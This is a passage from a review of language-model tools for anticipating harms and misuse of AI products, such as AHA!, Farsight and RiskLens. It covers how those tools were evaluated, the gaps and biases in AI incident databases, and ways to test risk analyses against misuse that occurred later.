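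*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that starts from a description of a planned system, such as one that screens job applicants. A language model, GPT-3, lists the people the system could affect, and the tool pairs each of them with each kind of error the system could make. For every pair, the tool writes the opening of a short story, such as one about a qualified applicant whom the system rejects. Paid online participants and GPT-3 then complete the story by describing the harm.

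The tool produced 4,113 descriptions of harm for five planned systems. The 98 people and the model came up with similar numbers of distinct harms but different kinds, so using both gave a wider range than either alone. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found some harms they thought they would have missed. They also pointed out that users of the tool have to read through a long list instead of thinking up harms themselves.

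AHA! is poorly suited to finding misuse because each story begins with an error by the system, but its pilot tests suggest a way to adapt it. When the story did not explain what the system's output was for, both the volunteers and GPT-3 tended to describe problematic uses of the system instead of the consequences of an error. The researchers added an explanation to prevent this, and an analyst looking for misuse could leave that explanation out.

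Rao and colleagues describe ExploreGen, a tool that uses a language model to generate possible uses of an AI technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU AI Act. A supplier could compare such a list with its product's intended purpose and consider any plausible use outside that purpose in its misuse analysis.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for developers who write instructions for language models. As a developer writes, the tool displays news stories from the AI Incident Database whose wording resembles the instructions. It also generates possible uses, including misuses, and lists whom each might harm and how.

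Their evaluation is the most informative of the group because it had a comparison condition. They randomly assigned 42 Google employees to the full tool, a simpler version, or a written guide based on existing methods. Participants first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help, then used their assigned aid on a different task, and finally listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. On average, those who had used the full tool named 2.4 more harms the second time, and those who had used the simpler version named 3.0 more. The number barely changed for the group with the guide.

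Afterwards, users of both versions also thought about misuse more often than users of the guide did. Most participants had begun by considering how the software might fail, which fits what Rao and colleagues found in model cards.

It is unclear whether the additional scenarios were any better. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored how likely and how severe each harm was, and the average scores did not change significantly. But the raters barely agreed, with kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With such noisy scores, the study could easily have missed a real improvement or decline.

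*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that relies more heavily on past incidents. It compares a new product with 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository on eight features, such as the type of technology, the industry and the intended users, and on the wording of their descriptions. The tool shows the five closest incidents, and a language model writes a scenario in which something similar happens with the new product. For an email marketing program, RiskLens found a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A simpler search based only on wording returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge.

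GPT-4o judged the RiskLens suggestion more relevant than the simpler search's in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86%. However, the researchers had also used GPT-4o's relevance scores to train RiskLens, so the tool was trained to match the preferences of the model that later judged it. A check on 50 comparisons is more reassuring, because a human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. RiskLens did nearly as well on products that appeared in the 20 months after its training data ended, winning 128 of 150 comparisons. Its suggestions therefore still looked relevant to newer products, but this test did not measure whether the suggested misuse went on to happen.

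Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people to plan a risk assessment before and after using RiskLens. The participants rated their second plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, and nobody else rated the plans, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt.

The evidence therefore supports the claim of more scenarios, but not yet of better ones. Having more scenarios is useful, but it adds work if someone has to read them all. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes software that asks GPT-4.1 for a single risk in under ten words, with malicious use as one of six categories. Such a short suggestion is easy to review, but it leaves little room for the actor, the steps and the harm that a threat profile needs.

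### What the records leave out

A tool that learns from incident records will have the same gaps as the records. Journalists are more likely to cover a fake video of a politician than a false invoice sent to a plumber, and they write more about large companies in English-speaking countries. Language models may have a similar bias. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) warns that their suggestions can reflect biases in their training data.

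Careless misuse is probably the most underreported kind. Overreliance and loss of human agency made up only 2% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues studied, though trusting a wrong answer must be one of the most common ways to misuse a chatbot. Most people who trust a wrong answer never tell a reporter, and many never find out that it was wrong.

The databases also use different definitions of an incident, which makes trends hard to identify. Malicious use accounts for 22% of incidents in Rao and colleagues' study and 43% in Allmendinger and colleagues'. Misuse may have become more common between January 2025 and September 2026. But the later study took most of its incidents from the OECD monitor, which the earlier one did not use, so the change of source could explain much of the difference. Other cases may never reach an AI database. According to slides published by NIST, about seven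 organisations record AI or algorithmic incidents, while about nine deal with online or child safety and 23 with other kinds of incident reporting.

Misuse that a supplier prevents seldom leaves a public record. If a bank predicts a voice-cloning scam and blocks it, the scam does not appear in incident databases, and the prediction may later look like a false alarm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have harmed people, property or the environment but did not. That definition would help, though someone would still have to report these events.

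Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people tend to think an event was more predictable once they know how it turned out. Because of this hindsight bias, a reviewer who has read about a fatal crash may accept a vague sentence such as "users may rely on the system too much" as a prediction of it.

Dating incidents by when they were recorded, rather than when the harm began, can give companies too much credit for anticipating risks. Where the databases contain both dates, an incident was typically recorded 117 days after the harm began. When Allmendinger and colleagues used the recording date, another 106 incidents appeared to involve a risk that a company had already disclosed. In those cases, the company had disclosed the risk only after the harm had begun.

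### Testing an analysis against later misuse

Checking whether an analysis named the misuse that later occurred requires a copy unchanged since the product's release, and few suppliers publish one. The 2020 report for NHTSA on a Level 3 motorway system is an exception, and researchers could compare its ten driver events with what drivers of such cars now do.

The scenarios in the analysis must also be specific, because almost any analysis looks good if incidents are matched to its scenarios loosely. When Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to company filings by 24 types of risk, they found that companies had failed to disclose the risk in 50% of cases. This fell to 42% with seven broad groups and to 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted, though the companies' predictions were no better.

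Suppose a supplier lists 40 misuse scenarios before release. Within two years, 12 kinds of misuse come to light, and nine of them are on the list, so the supplier anticipated three-quarters of the known kinds. But a supplier that listed 1,000 scenarios might have covered all 12 without much insight, so a researcher should also check how many of the 12 were among the ten scenarios the supplier considered most serious. Some of the 31 scenarios that did not come true were unlikely all along, while safeguards may have stopped others. Only the supplier's logs of blocked attempts could be used to tell these apart.

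To guard against hindsight bias, the researcher could mix the 12 real misuses with 12 invented ones and ask people who don't know which are real to match them to the analysis. If the invented ones matched just as often, the analysis would be too vague to count as a prediction. Language models could do the matching only if their training ended before the incidents, since otherwise their training data might include news reports about them.

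The AI Incident Database describes a method that could help to prepare material for reviewers. The company Trustible has a model rewrite each incident as a statement of purpose that somebody could plausibly have written before the system went into use. Trustible uses these statements to match companies' planned systems with past incidents. The statements would also describe a product to reviewers without revealing what went wrong.

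European authorities may be the first to have the documents needed to compare providers' risk analyses with reported incidents. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027, providers will have to document their risk analysis and report serious incidents, though the incident reports will not be public. The comparison may still lack the most instructive cases, because a provider whose analysis missed a misuse may try to avoid reporting it by calling it unexpected.
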